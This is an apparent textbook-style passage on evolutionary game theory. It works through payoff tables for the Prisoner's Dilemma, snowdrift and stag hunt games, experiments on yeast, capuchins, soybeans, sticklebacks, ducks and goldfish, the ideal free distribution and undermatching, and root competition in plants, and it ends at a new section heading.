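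In the equal-payoff game, a population that circles the equilibrium still matches it on average. Over a complete cycle, rock's share ends where it began, so its growth rate, s − p, must average zero. Scissors and paper therefore have the same average share, and by the same argument so does rock. A biologist who sampled such a population over many whole cycles would find one third of each type on average, even though the population might never have been in that state.

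## What separates antagonistic from cooperative interactions?

Biologists call an interaction cooperative when both parties gain from it, but in game theory a cooperative game is one in which the players can make enforceable agreements. A flower and the bee that pollinates it both gain, but their game is non-cooperative because nothing enforces an agreement between them. Two neighbours who sign an enforceable settlement over a boundary are in a cooperative game, even if one of them ends up with less land.

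### Classifying interactions by their effects

Ecologists classify an interaction by how each party's presence affects the other's fitness.

| Interaction | Effect on one party | Effect on the other | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition** | loss | loss | two trees that shade each other |
| **Predation and parasitism** | gain | loss | lynx and hare, tapeworm and host |
| **Mutualism** | gain | gain | bee and flower |

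Predation and parasitism are antagonistic because one party gains at the other's expense. A single contest between competitors also has a winner and a loser, but competition counts as a loss for both because each would do better without the other.

The table compares an organism's fitness with and without the other party, whereas a Nash equilibrium depends on how the organism's available strategies compare with each other. Partners in a mutualism can therefore still have conflicting interests. Legumes such as soybeans house bacteria called rhizobia in root swellings called nodules. The bacteria fix nitrogen, converting nitrogen gas into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Both benefit, but fixing nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could otherwise use for their own growth. Antagonists can also share some interests. For example, a cheetah and a gazelle both waste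 energy in a chase that the gazelle is certain to win.

### Three games about helping

Whether helping is an equilibrium depends on the ranking of four payoffs. R is the payoff when both players help, P when neither does, T for receiving help without giving it, and S for giving help without receiving it. The tables below show the payoff to the player on the left.

In the **Prisoner's Dilemma**, T > R > P > S. Suppose that helping costs the helper 1 and gives the other player 3.

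| | Other helps | Other does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | 2 | −1 |
| **Do not help** | 3 | 0 |

A player's payoff is 1 higher if it doesn't help, whatever the other player does. The only equilibrium is for neither to help, although both would be better off if both did. Plants that grow extra roots to take nutrients from a neighbour's soil may be in this position.

In the **snowdrift game**, T > R > S > P. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* tells the usual story of two people in a car on a blocked road. Getting home is worth b to each, and clearing the snow costs c, which they split if both dig. With b = 3 and c = 2 the payoffs are:

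| | Other digs | Other stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
| **Dig** | 2 | 1 |
| **Stay in the car** | 3 | 0 |

Each player's best response is to do the opposite of the other. The game has two equilibria in which one player digs and the other sits, and a mixed one in which each digs half the time. In a population where pairs meet at random and have no cue for deciding who digs, the half-and-half mix is the ESS.

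Subtracting 1 from every number in this table gives the Hawk-Dove table for V = 2 and C = 4, with digging in place of Dove and staying in the car in place of Hawk. A model of animals fighting over food and a model of people sharing a chore therefore have the same equilibria.

In the **stag hunt**, R > T ≥ P > S. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

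| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 3 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 2 | 2 |

The stag hunt has two strict equilibria, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, so each strategy is an ESS. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, so a few stag hunters cannot invade a population of hare hunters, even though everyone would gain if they all switched. Mutual help is a Nash equilibrium of this non-cooperative game, so it needs no binding agreement or outside enforcement.

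*Why humans might help strangers* criticizes researchers for assuming that every social dilemma is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Most theoretical and laboratory studies of human cooperation have made this assumption, so researchers have had to invoke repeated meetings or kinship to explain why people help. In the other two games, some helping is stable without either.

### Yeast that share sugar

Baker's yeast grows best on the simple sugars glucose and fructose, but it can also live on sucrose by making invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into those two sugars. The reaction takes place near the cell wall, and a cell captures only about 1 per cent of the sugar its enzyme releases. The rest drifts away to other cells. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a commentary on this research, describes how Jeff Gore and colleagues tested the consequences in 2009. They made a strain that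 avoids the burden of producing invertase and grew it together with producers. In most cases the two strains converged on a stable mixture, as theory predicts for a snowdrift game.

Producers give away so much sugar that their survival needs explaining. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fraction f of cells make invertase. Every cell gets 0.99f units of sugar from the common pool, and a producer gets an extra 0.01 but loses 0.02 by making the enzyme. If growth is proportional to sugar, a producer is always 0.01 worse off than a non-producer, and producers die out as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

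Now suppose that growth rises with the square root of the sugar, so that the first traces matter most.

- When producers are very rare, a producer gets √0.01 − 0.02 = 0.08 and a non-producer gets almost nothing.
- When nearly every cell is a producer, a producer gets √1 − 0.02 = 0.98 and a non-producer gets √0.99, or about 0.995.

Producers and non-producers each do better when they are rare, and they do equally well when about 6 per cent of the cells are producers. The 1 per cent that a producer keeps helps it a lot when the population is starving but very little when it is well fed.

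If pairs meet at random and play the snowdrift game above, the population's average payoff is highest when everyone digs. But in *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) combined experiments with a mathematical model and found that a yeast population can do best when some of its cells make no invertase.

The experiments by Gore and colleagues are good evidence that selection can hold helpers and non-helpers in balance, but this may seldom happen in wild yeast. In *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, Bozdag and Greig (2014) examined 110 strains from natural habitats and found that all of them made invertase. The only genetic variants were three strains from sucrose-rich nectar, which carried extra copies of the invertase gene and made more of the enzyme. Differences between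 yeast populations may therefore reflect how much sucrose is available locally.

### Capuchins in a stag hunt

In *Cooperation in brown capuchin monkeys*, Baruah, Call and Seed (2026) gave two groups of monkeys at Edinburgh Zoo a choice modelled on the stag hunt. Four "Hare" boxes held raisins, peanuts and maize flakes, which a monkey could reach by pressing a lever. One "Stag" box, nearly a metre long, held better food, including grapes and apple slices, but it opened only while two monkeys pressed levers at opposite ends. Each group had six one-hour sessions with all five boxes. Earlier experiments had mostly assigned partners, but these monkeys could work with anyone in their group or alone.

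The East group, with 22 animals, opened the Stag box 306 times, and the West group, with 18, opened it 54 times. Fourteen animals in the East group and 13 in the West took part at least once, but participation was very uneven, and one monkey helped in 143 of the East group's 306 successes.

Before these sessions, the researchers had measured how closely each pair of monkeys would feed together. Pairs that tolerated each other at food were more likely to cooperate, but time spent close together in daily life did not reliably predict cooperation. One possible explanation is that a monkey has less to gain from the Stag box if it expects its partner to drive it off.

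Monkeys in the East group also responded to whether a partner was present. In the researchers' statistical model, each monkey averaged 3.3 presses on the Stag box per session with a partner and 2.4 without one. They pressed the Hare boxes less with a partner, averaging 6.8 presses compared with 10.3 without one. The West group showed no such difference. The researchers did not see any monkey clearly try to recruit a partner by gesture or gaze.

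The monkeys reached the joint outcome without any agreement, but they had not necessarily settled at the stag-hunt equilibrium. Baruah and colleagues did not vary the rewards, and they say they did not design the study to test how payoffs affect the decision to cooperate. A monkey that tried the Stag box alone lost only a little time, since the Hare boxes were still there afterwards, whereas a hunter in the model who waits for the stag gives up the hare. Most of the animals in each group were close relatives, so kinship may also have played a part.

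Experiments that do vary the rewards have had mixed results. Petrova (2026), in a Russian news article on the capuchin study, describes an earlier experiment in which chimpanzees worked alone when the rewards were equal and switched to working together when that brought a larger reward. Dogs in a similar test preferred to work alone whatever the reward for cooperating.

### How a Prisoner's Dilemma can turn into another game

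**Repetition.** Suppose that two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma above have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round, which gives them five rounds on average. A "reciprocator" helps at first and stops for good once its partner fails to help. The expected totals are:

| | Other reciprocates | Other never helps |
|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocate** | 10 | −1 |
| **Never help** | 3 | 0 |

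The payoffs are now ordered as in a stag hunt. Mutual reciprocity is an equilibrium, and so is never helping. Reciprocators spread once they make up more than an eighth of the population. For a benefit b and a cost c, reciprocity is an equilibrium whenever the chance of another round is at least c/b, which is one-third here. However, reciprocity is not an ESS, because individuals that help unconditionally do just as well among reciprocators. They can therefore become common by drift, which makes the population easy to exploit.

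Reciprocity of this kind requires a player to remember what its partner did. Alexandre Morozov and Alexander Feigel published a less demanding model in 2026, according to a Hebrew report by the science site Hayadan (2026). In it, cooperation can evolve without kinship, public reputations or elaborate rules for reciprocating, if individuals recognize their opponents and respond differently to each.

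**Relatedness and partner choice.** Both can work by changing who meets whom. Let p be the chance that a helper's partner is also a helper, and q the chance that a non-helper's partner is a helper. A helper then gets 3p − 1 on average and a non-helper gets 3q, so helping pays when p − q is greater than 1/3. In general the condition is

b·(p − q) > c.

If meetings are random, p equals q and selection never favors helping. If a gene causes its carriers to help and full siblings interact, p − q is 1/2, so helping spreads in this example. For half-siblings it is 1/4, which is too small for helping to spread. Replacing p − q with relatedness r gives the rule rb > c, which William Hamilton derived in 1964. Partner choice can also make p larger than q among unrelated individuals. If individuals leave partners that don't help, helpers end up mostly with one another.

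Sanctions make helping the best response to a partner who helps if a player who fails to help loses more than 1. But imposing the penalty may lower a player's own payoff, so its willingness to do so needs explaining. In *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, West, Kiers and colleagues explained it for legumes with a model in which sanctions benefit the plant that imposes them. A plant gets more benefit from its resources when it supplies more of them to its more productive nodules. Sanctioning is therefore also a best response, and the game is still non-cooperative.

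### How soybeans penalize bacteria that fix no nitrogen

A legume usually hosts several strains of rhizobia at once. A strain that fixes little nitrogen saves energy for its own growth, while the nitrogen from the other strains keeps the plant alive. If the plant treated all its nodules alike, selection would favour strains that fix very little. Choosing partners cannot fully prevent this, because legumes do not consistently keep such strains out of their roots.

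In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues tested whether soybeans penalize these bacteria. They took a strain that normally fixes nitrogen and almost completely stopped it from doing so by replacing the air around the nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen. This left so little nitrogen gas that they estimated fixation at about 1 per cent of normal. Because the bacteria were genetically the same in both treatments, any difference in their reproduction had to come from the treatment.

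The researchers did this to whole plants, to half of a plant's root system and to single nodules, and compared each with controls in ordinary air. At all three scales, the bacteria that could not fix nitrogen reproduced less, by about half overall. They also survived less well in sand over the following five months.

The plants seem to have restricted the oxygen supply. Within 48 hours, the nodules without nitrogen gas had less oxygen inside and had become less permeable to it. The researchers calculated that even 1 per cent of normal fixation would have given the bacteria enough nitrogen to quadruple in number during the ten-day single-nodule experiment, which counts against the simpler explanation that the bacteria ran short of nitrogen.

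This is strong evidence that soybeans reduce the fitness of rhizobia that stop fixing nitrogen, at least when every bacterium in a nodule stops at once. Each nodule in the experiment contained a single strain. When two strains share a nodule, the nitrogen fixed by one could partly protect a strain that fixes none, which may help explain why non-fixing strains remain common in some soils.

### Why predator and prey payoffs cannot simply be added

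Selection favours some hares over other hares and some lynxes over other lynxes, so payoffs within each species have a common scale. Payoffs to a hare and a lynx do not, because a lynx with many offspring does not outcompete a hare with few. Counting offspring in both species does not provide a common scale, since one surviving offspring may be a small part of a codfish's possible success but most of an elephant's.

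Finding a Nash equilibrium doesn't require measuring players' payoffs on a common scale. A best response depends only on how a player ranks its own options, so multiplying all of one player's payoffs by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the equilibria. Nash called it "unnecessarily restrictive" to assume that different players' payoffs are comparable, even in cooperative games.

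The sum of the payoffs does change, however. Consider an encounter with three possible outcomes, again with invented numbers:

| Outcome | Predator | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| **No chase** | 0 | 0 |
| **Chase, prey escapes** | −1 | −1 |
| **Chase, predator catches prey** | 5 | −50 |

A capture gives the predator a payoff of 5 and the prey a payoff of −50, which add up to −45. If a biologist measures the predator's payoffs in units a tenth the size, its gain becomes 50 and the sum becomes zero, but neither animal has any reason to behave differently. Whether a predator-prey game is positive-sum, as one simulation has suggested, therefore depends on how the modellers scale the two animals' payoffs relative to each other.

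A better test is whether the players have strictly opposed interests. They do if, whenever one player prefers outcome A to outcome B, the other prefers B to A, and the same holds for gambles between outcomes. The result doesn't depend on the units used for payoffs. In the table, the animals' interests are not strictly opposed, because both do better with no chase than with a failed one. If chases never failed, only the first and last outcomes would remain, and the animals' interests would be strictly opposed. Multiplying the predator's payoffs by ten would then make the game zero-sum, and von Neumann's minimax theorem would apply.

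The same reasoning holds for any finite two-player game. If the players' interests are strictly opposed in this sense, some choice of units makes the game zero-sum, but no choice does if there is an outcome both would rather avoid. Predators and prey can share such outcomes, such as a chase in which both use energy and neither gains anything, so their games are not necessarily zero-sum even though predation is antagonistic.

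### The dispute over bargaining and sexual selection

Most biologists treat animal interactions as non-cooperative games, but Roughgarden, Oishi and Akçay (2006), in *Reproductive Social Behavior*, proposed using cooperative game theory to model reproductive behaviour. They wanted to replace Darwin's theory of sexual selection, which explains traits such as antlers and bright plumage by competition for mates and mate choice. In their account, animals exchange direct benefits, such as help with raising young, and reach terms through bargaining and side payments.

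The mathematics came from another of Nash's papers of 1950, on how two parties should divide the gains from an agreement. Let d₁ and d₂ be what they get if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible pair of payoffs u₁ and u₂ that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)·(u₂ − d₂).

Suppose two birds can share a total payoff of 12 if they breed together, while alone one would get 4 and the other 2. Agreement adds 6 to their combined payoff, and the Nash bargaining solution splits this gain equally, giving them 7 and 5. The solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of the two birds' gains. Measuring one bird's payoffs in different units multiplies that product by a constant, which does not change the outcome that maximizes it, so the two birds' payoffs do not need a common scale.

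Forty evolutionary biologists wrote 10 letters rejecting the paper's criticisms, according to Clutton-Brock (2007) in *Sexual Selection in Males and Females*. Geoff Parker signed both the letter from Lessells, Bennett and colleagues (2006), *Debating sexual selection and mating strategies*, and the one from Pizzari, Birkhead and colleagues (2006), whose full title described sexual selection as "the best explanation" of reproductive behaviour. The historian and biologist Michael Ghiselin objected in the magazine of the California Academy of Sciences that Roughgarden had made up a quotation from Darwin by joining phrases from different pages.

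Much of the argument was about whether sexual selection happens at all. Roughgarden and Akçay (2010), in *Do we need a Sexual Selection 2.0?*, listed species, including the peacock and the barn swallow, in which they said detailed studies had failed to confirm the theory. They claimed that no one had demonstrated sexual selection in a single case. Shuker (2010), in *Sexual selection*, replied that sexual selection requires only competition for mates and heritable traits that affect success in that competition. Male guppies differ in colour, and these differences are partly inherited and influence mating success. Shuker's argument is stronger, because one good case refutes a claim that there are none. Clutton-Brock accepted, however, that sex differences have more varied causes than early theorists supposed, and that biologists had neglected competition among females.

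Shuker also pointed out that sexual selection can operate whether mates treat each other cooperatively or selfishly. The use of bargaining theory therefore needs its own justification. The main difficulty is enforcement, because something has to stop a parent from doing slightly less than its agreed share of the work when it would gain by doing so.

Roughgarden and Akçay responded by separating two processes. Animals may reach a bargaining solution through their behaviour within a lifetime, while selection between generations remains purely competitive and leads to an ESS. Roughgarden (2007), in *Two-tier modeling of social behavior*, reported that the social system as a whole can then be an ESS even if the individual behavioural strategies are not. This is coherent but doesn't remove the problem, because a mutant that takes part in the bargaining and then shirks must still do worse than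 the others, and the model has to include whatever makes it do worse, such as a partner that stops helping. The bargaining then becomes part of a larger non-cooperative game, which is how Nash himself proposed to treat it. Binmore (2010), in *Bargaining in biology?*, a survey of bargaining theory for biologists, was harsher and used Roughgarden's book *The Genial Gene* as "a case study in mistakes to be avoided".

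Great tits feed their chicks more when their partner does, contrary to models in which each parent tries to leave the work to the other. Roughgarden and Akçay explain this by treating the parents as a team that maximizes the output of the nest. A non-cooperative model could also produce this behavior, for example if a partner's frequent visits signal that the chicks are hungry.

Roughgarden, in *Negotiation of Mutualism*, also applied bargaining to legumes and rhizobia. The model uses the growth rates of the plant and the nodule as payoffs and predicts that their exchange of materials will reach the Nash bargaining solution. This need not conflict with the soybean experiment. If a plant can cut a nodule's oxygen supply, that ability changes what each side would get without an agreement, and therefore the terms of the exchange. The experiment showed that soybeans respond to a nodule that stops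 fixing nitrogen, but it did not test whether the normal exchange maximizes the product in Nash's formula, as the model predicts.

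## How do competitors of one species divide food and space?

Competitors can harm one another without fighting or even meeting. When another duck joins a flock that people are feeding, there is less bread for each of the others, and some may now do better elsewhere. The best place for each animal depends on where the rest are, so choosing a place is a game. Each animal plays against the whole population at once, rather than against one opponent at a time as in the Hawk-Dove game.

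In a 1969–70 paper on how birds spread over habitats, Stephen Fretwell and Henry Lucas proposed the ideal free distribution, a spread of animals over places in which none would do better by moving. The animals are "ideal" because they know how good every place is, and "free" because they can settle anywhere without penalty and on equal terms with the residents. Fretwell and Lucas also assumed that all the animals compete equally well and that each one's payoff falls as its habitat fills up.

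### Habitat choice as a game

In this game, a pure strategy is a choice of "patch", the ecologists' word for a separate area of habitat with its own food supply. At the ideal free distribution, every occupied patch gives the same payoff and no empty patch offers a higher one. Křivan, Cressman and Schneider (2008), in *The ideal free distribution*, point out that this is exactly the condition for a Nash equilibrium, although the paper that introduced the distribution didn't use the term.

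Suppose that n₁ animals live in one habitat and n₂ in another, with these payoffs:

- habitat 1: 3·(1 − n₁/60)
- habitat 2: 2·(1 − n₂/30)

The payoff here is the population's growth rate per head, as in Křivan and Sirot's (2002) *Habitat Selection by Two Competing Species in a Two-Habitat Environment*, and the numbers are scaled up from one of its examples. The first animals to arrive should all settle in habitat 1. Once 20 live there, each gets a payoff of 2, the same as a lone animal would get in habitat 2, so later arrivals should use both habitats. In a population of 55, 40 animals live in habitat 1 and 15 in habitat 2, and each gets 1. In a population of 90, 60 live in habitat 1 and 30 in habitat 2, and each gets 0, so the population stops growing.

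This distribution does not give the animals their highest average payoff. If four of the 40 animals in habitat 1 moved to habitat 2, the average would rise from 1 to about 1.04. But the animals in habitat 2 would then get 0.73 each and those in habitat 1 would get 1.2, so some would move back.

### The matching rule

Geoff Parker derived a simpler version in 1978 for places where food arrives steadily and the animals eat it at once. If food arrives in patch i at rate rᵢ and nᵢ equal competitors share it, each gets rᵢ/nᵢ. Two occupied patches give the same payoff when

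r₁/n₁ = r₂/n₂, or n₁/n₂ = r₁/r₂.

The animals should therefore divide in the same ratio as the food. Biologists call this input matching.

Suppose 12 animals feed in two patches, where food arrives at 2 items a minute and 1 item a minute. If their numbers match the food supply, 8 animals feed in the better patch and 4 in the poorer one, and each gets 0.25 items a minute. An animal that moved to the poorer patch would share 1 item a minute with four others and get only 0.2. One that moved to the better patch would share 2 items a minute with eight others and get only about 0.22. If the animals were split 7 and 5 instead, one in the poorer patch could raise its intake from 0.2 to 0.25 by moving.

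No patch stays empty under this rule, because a lone animal there would get all of the patch's food. As long as neither patch is empty, the average intake is the same however the animals divide between them, because 12 animals share 3 items. But the rule applies only to this kind of food supply. Křivan and colleagues complain that researchers have often treated it as the general prediction and applied it to food that builds up between visits, where the ideal free distribution can be quite different.

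### Why equal payoffs are not enough

Biologists cited the ideal free distribution as an example of an evolutionarily stable strategy for decades before anyone proved that it was one. Equal payoffs alone don't prove stability. An animal gets a quarter of an item per minute whether it spends two-thirds of its time in the better patch, half its time there, or none. As at the Hawk-Dove mix, a rare mutant does as well as everyone else and could spread by drift. Its spread would shift the distribution of the whole population, and the new distribution might favour the mutant.

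In *Migration Dynamics for the Ideal Free Distribution*, Cressman and Křivan (2006) proved that it never does, provided that the payoff in every patch falls with crowding. Křivan (2008), in the lecture notes *Evolutionary games and population dynamics*, gives a short version of the proof. Let pᵢ be the share of animals in patch i at the ideal free distribution, V the payoff they all get there, and qᵢ the shares after mutants have disturbed the population. An animal that keeps to the old strategy now does better than the average animal by

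sum over all patches of (pᵢ − qᵢ)·(Vᵢ − V),

where Vᵢ is the new payoff in patch i. If a patch has become too crowded, pᵢ − qᵢ is negative, and so is Vᵢ − V. If it has become too empty, both are positive. The product is positive either way, so the old strategy always beats the average and selection pushes the population back.

In the example, suppose mutants have shifted the population to 6 animals in each patch. Each animal now gets 1/3 of an item per minute in the better patch and 1/6 in the poorer one. An animal that still spends two-thirds of its time in the better patch gets 0.28 items per minute, while the population average is 0.25.

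The proof fails if animals do better with some company than alone, because they may then prefer a crowded patch. It also doesn't automatically extend to prey whose predators move too, or to two competing species, for which a Nash equilibrium can be unstable.

Cressman and Křivan also found that animals need to know surprisingly little to reach this distribution. They reach it if no animal moves to a patch with a lower payoff and some always move to the best patch. Animals that each sample one other patch at random, and return if they find less food there, meet both conditions in the long run. Even animals that never move can end up at the ideal free distribution, because the payoff is zero everywhere if the population in each habitat grows until births balance deaths, as with the 60 and 30 animals above.

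Later mathematical work has mostly strengthened this result. Cantrell and Cosner (2025) report that in many single-species models, ways of moving that lead to an ideal free distribution are optimal in some sense, but that models in which predators and prey both evolve their movements are more complicated.

### Sticklebacks and ducks

Manfred Milinski carried out the best-known early test in 1979. He fed water fleas to six sticklebacks at the two ends of a tank, and the fish took about four minutes to settle. When one end received five times as much food as the other, an average of 4.4 times as many fish gathered there. That is 4.9 of the six fish, and an exact match to the food ratio would have been 5. When one end received twice as much food, it drew 1.7 times as many fish, or 3.8 where an exact match would have been 4. Milinski did not record how much each fish ate, so the experiment could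 not show whether they all did equally well.

*Competitive Foraging in Mallards* (Harper, 1982) describes an experiment on how ducks divide between two feeding sites. In the winter of 1979–80, two people stood 20 metres apart beside a lake in Cambridge and threw pieces of bread to a flock of 33 ducks. When both threw a 2-gram piece every five seconds, the flock divided about equally. When one site received twice as much bread as the other, 11 ducks would be expected at the poorer site if the flock divided in proportion to the food. Within 80 seconds, the average number there was statistically indistinguishable from 11, though the number in single trials ranged from 8 to 13.

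The ducks settled before most of them had eaten anything, so they cannot have been comparing their own intake at the two sites. Harper suspected that they were watching how often bread landed. To check, the throwers kept the same rhythm at both sites but used 4-gram pieces at one and 2-gram pieces at the other. At first the ducks divided equally. After about four and a half minutes they began to move towards the larger pieces, and by 6 minutes 20 seconds their numbers again matched the two-to-one ratio of food. They evidently judged the sites first by how often bread landed and later adjusted for the size of the pieces.

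The ducks could produce this result if each used a mixed strategy of going to the poorer site with a probability of one-third. If they chose independently, the number at the poorer site would vary around 11 from trial to trial in a predictable way. The number varied this way in November and January, but not in December, when four dominant ducks kept together and the others avoided them. The poorer site attracted an average of 14 ducks when the four were at the better site, and only 9 when they were at the poorer one.

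The ducks shared the bread very unequally. In 11 trials with a single feeding site, six birds took 59 per cent of the 1,204 pieces. Each of the six took at least 8 per cent, whereas an equal share would have been 3 per cent. A close match between the flock's distribution and the food supply is therefore weak evidence for the original model, because it can occur even when individual birds receive very different payoffs.

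### Too few animals in the better patch

In both experiments the better patch had slightly fewer animals than matching predicts. This pattern, called undermatching, has turned up in most tests. Earn and Johnstone (1997), in *A systematic error in tests of ideal free theory*, argued that part of it comes from how researchers average their data. Suppose the food in each patch fluctuates, so that the better patch has 1 or 3 units, the poorer one has 0.5 or 1.5, and the four combinations are equally common. The averages are still 2 and 1. If 12 animals track the food perfectly, the number in the better patch will be 8, 4.8, 10.3 or 8, with an average of about 7.8. The ratio of the average numbers is then 1.84 instead of 2, so the animals seem to undermatch even though they tracked the food perfectly.

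Earn and Johnstone estimated the size of this effect from how much the animals' numbers varied in 15 experiments. The table shows some of their cases. Its last column converts their estimates into the ratio of animals that perfect tracking would produce.

| | Ratio of food | Observed ratio of animals | Ratio expected after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mallards** | 2 | 1.91 | 1.97 |
| **Sticklebacks** | 2 | 1.70 | 1.91 |
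| **Sticklebacks** | 5 | 4.36 | 4.26 |
| **Wood ants** | 3.28 | 2.67 | 3.20 |
| **Cichlid fish** | 2 | 1.74 | 1.79 |
| **Cichlid fish** | 5 | 2.28 | 3.57 |
| **Goldfish** | 2 | 1.38 | 1.88 |
| **Two-spotted gobies** | 8 | 3.66 | 5.28 |

The correction accounts for more than half of the undermatching in only 6 of Earn and Johnstone's 15 cases, although they wrote that it frequently accounts for most of it. The correction may even be too large, because it treats all the variation in the animals' numbers as a response to changes in food, and some of it was probably aimless movement. Averaging explains the stickleback result at a five-to-one food ratio but leaves most of the goldfish result unexplained.

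The remaining explanations are that the animals may be at a Nash equilibrium of a more complicated game than Parker's, or that they may be failing to reach one. Measuring how much each animal eats can help distinguish these explanations, because at an equilibrium an animal should not be able to eat more by spending more time in the other patch, after accounting for any disadvantages of doing so.

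If some animals are better at getting food, the equilibrium depends on the total competitive ability in each patch, not the number of animals. Suppose that 6 of the 12 animals are strong and each gets twice as much food as a weak animal in the same patch. If each strong animal counts as two, the total is 18, and the better patch must hold 12 at equilibrium. It can do so with 6 strong animals and no weak ones, 5 strong and 2 weak, 4 and 4, or 3 and 6. Alasdair Houston and John McNamara pointed out in 1988 that these arrangements are not equally likely if chance decides among them. Only one selection of animals gives the first arrangement, but 90 give the second, 225 the third and 20 the fourth. The average number of animals in the better patch is therefore 7.8, so this too produces slight undermatching.

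In *A test of the ideal free distribution with unequal competitors*, Sutherland, Townsend and Patmore (1988) tested this idea on seven goldfish, six at a time, in every combination. They dropped a worm into one end of the tank every ten seconds and into the other every twenty. The fish differed consistently in how much they caught. As the theory predicts, when an end held few fish, they tended to be the better competitors.

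But the better end attracted 3.48 fish on average instead of 4, and every one of the seven caught more per minute there than at the other end. The best competitor caught about 2.5 worms a minute at the better end and 1.6 at the poorer one. All of them could have gained by spending more time at the better end, so they were not at equilibrium even when their differences are taken into account. They did not get closer to it with practice. Harper's ducks also fitted the theory poorly. He estimated that each dominant bird deterred others as much as 2.2 ordinary ducks would, but counting each dominant bird as 2.2 ducks did not make the distribution of ducks match that of the bread any better.

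**Imperfect perception.** Sutherland and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that goldfish cannot sample or judge the two ends well enough. They also compared their result with earlier experiments and found that individual intake differed more between patches when the food supplies were more unequal, as models of animals with limited perception predict.

Mistakes do not always lead to undermatching, however. Suppose that 3 of the 12 animals choose at random, putting an average of 1.5 in each patch. If the other 9 ignore them and divide two to one, the better patch ends up with 7.5 animals. If the 9 respond to the actual crowding, 6.5 of them will use the better patch, bringing its total back to 8. Cressman and Křivan found the same effect in a model with three patches. When the well-informed animals always went straight to the best patch, the population stayed exactly at the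 ideal free distribution until the random part of its movement reached about 20 per cent. When animals responded only weakly to small differences in payoff, any random movement caused undermatching. Mistakes therefore explain undermatching only if the other animals' choices do not fully correct for them.

In the 7 and 5 split above, an animal gains 0.05 items per minute by moving to the better patch. If the journey takes a minute, during which it eats nothing, moving increases its total intake only if more than five minutes remain when it sets out. A short experiment may therefore end with animals still in the poorer patch because they would gain nothing by leaving.

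Some patches also take more effort to stay in. In *Ideal Free Distributions of Stream Fish*, Tyler and Gilliam (1995) gave minnows a choice of two side-by-side patches in a tank of flowing water. When the current was faster in one patch, the fish favoured the slower one instead of matching the food supply. Their distribution also changed when the total amount of food rose, even though the ratio between the patches stayed the same. A model that included the effort of staying in each patch predicted these results, and the alternatives they tried did not. A distribution that undermatches the food could therefore still exactly match the fitness each patch offers.

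Animals in a crowd may lose more than a share of the food, because interference such as threats, theft and avoiding one another also wastes their time. If intake is inversely proportional to the square of the number present, the payoffs in the two patches are 2/n₁² and 1/n₂². They are equal when n₁/n₂ is the square root of 2, which puts about 7 animals in the better patch and 5 in the poorer one. This Nash equilibrium shows undermatching, because equal sharing would put 8 animals in the better patch. If crowding did less harm than equal sharing implies, the better patch would hold more than 8.

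Undermatching probably has no single cause. Costs explain the minnows' behavior well. Mistakes or limited sampling fit the goldfish better than unequal ability or interference does, because the goldfish were getting unequal payoffs at the two ends. Some fish do match closely. Křivan describes a 2006 experiment in which white cloud mountain minnows and giant danios divided between two feeders in nearly the same two-to-one ratio as the food.

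### Why plants may grow too many roots

A plant cannot move to a better patch, but it can grow roots into soil that a neighbour is using. In this game, a competitor's strategy includes how much to invest in getting food as well as where to look for it, and the equilibrium can leave all the competitors worse off.

Suppose two plants share soil with 12 units of nutrients. One unit of roots per plant is enough to take up all the nutrients, which the plants divide in proportion to their roots. Each unit of roots uses up 1 unit of nutrients.

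| | Neighbour grows 1 unit | Neighbour grows 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| **Grow 1 unit** | 5 | 3 |
| **Grow 2 units** | 6 | 4 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The extra roots bring in nothing new for the pair and only move nutrients from one plant to the other, yet each plant does better by growing them. If a plant can grow any amount, its payoff with r units against a neighbour's s units is

12·r/(r + s) − r.

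When two plants share nutrients, growing 3 units of roots is each plant's best response to the other growing 3, and each gets a payoff of 3. If a wall separated them and each had 6 units of nutrients, each would grow 1 unit of roots and get a payoff of 5. Ecologists call this loss from sharing a tragedy of the commons.

*Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition* (Gersani, Brown and colleagues, 2001) reports a test for this effect in soybeans. Some plants had soil to themselves, while others shared twice as much soil with a neighbour, so the amount of soil per plant was the same. The plants that shared grew 85 per cent more root mass and produced less seed, as the model predicts.

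Hess and de Kroon described a weakness in this design in 2007. A plant that shares a double portion of soil can also reach twice as much soil, and plants often grow more roots in a larger pot even when alone. The soybeans may therefore have been responding to space rather than to a neighbour. The two effects are hard to separate. If a researcher adds a second plant to a pot of the same size, each plant has half the nutrients, and adding fertilizer to compensate makes the soil richer than before. Later experiments with different species and designs gave conflicting results. McNickle and Brown reported in 2014 that some plants show no tragedy of the commons and that an ideal free distribution explains their root growth.

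*The exploitative segregation of plant roots* (Cabal, Martínez-García and colleagues, 2020) presents a model that could reconcile some of these findings by including where a plant puts its roots as well as how many it grows. Roots far from the stem use more resources, because the plant must also build and maintain the connection to them. Near its own stem, a plant can therefore compete hard for nutrients that a neighbour might take and still gain from doing so. Close to the neighbour's stem, the neighbour has the advantage, and the plant's roots no longer take up enough to make up for the resources they use. At equilibrium, each plant grows more roots near its own stem than it would alone, and fewer far away. Its total root growth can be higher or lower than it would be alone, depending on how close together the two plants are.

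The researchers tested this in a greenhouse by growing pepper plants alone or with a neighbour and dyeing the roots to show which plant they belonged to. Plants with a neighbour concentrated their roots near the stem and spread them less far, as the model predicted. This is better evidence for the game than a difference in total root mass, because a plant responding only to a larger volume of soil would not be expected to withdraw its roots from its neighbour's side.

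## Where should prey feed and predators hunt when each responds to the other?

In the ideal free distribution, animals spread out over food that stays in place. A predator's food can move away, and the best place for the prey depends on where the predator is. Most experiments have fixed the location of one side, for example by caging the predators and recording where the prey go, so that the prey weigh the food in each place against a fixed danger. When both are free to move, the predator gains by being near the prey, while the prey gain by staying away from it.

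### A game with two patches

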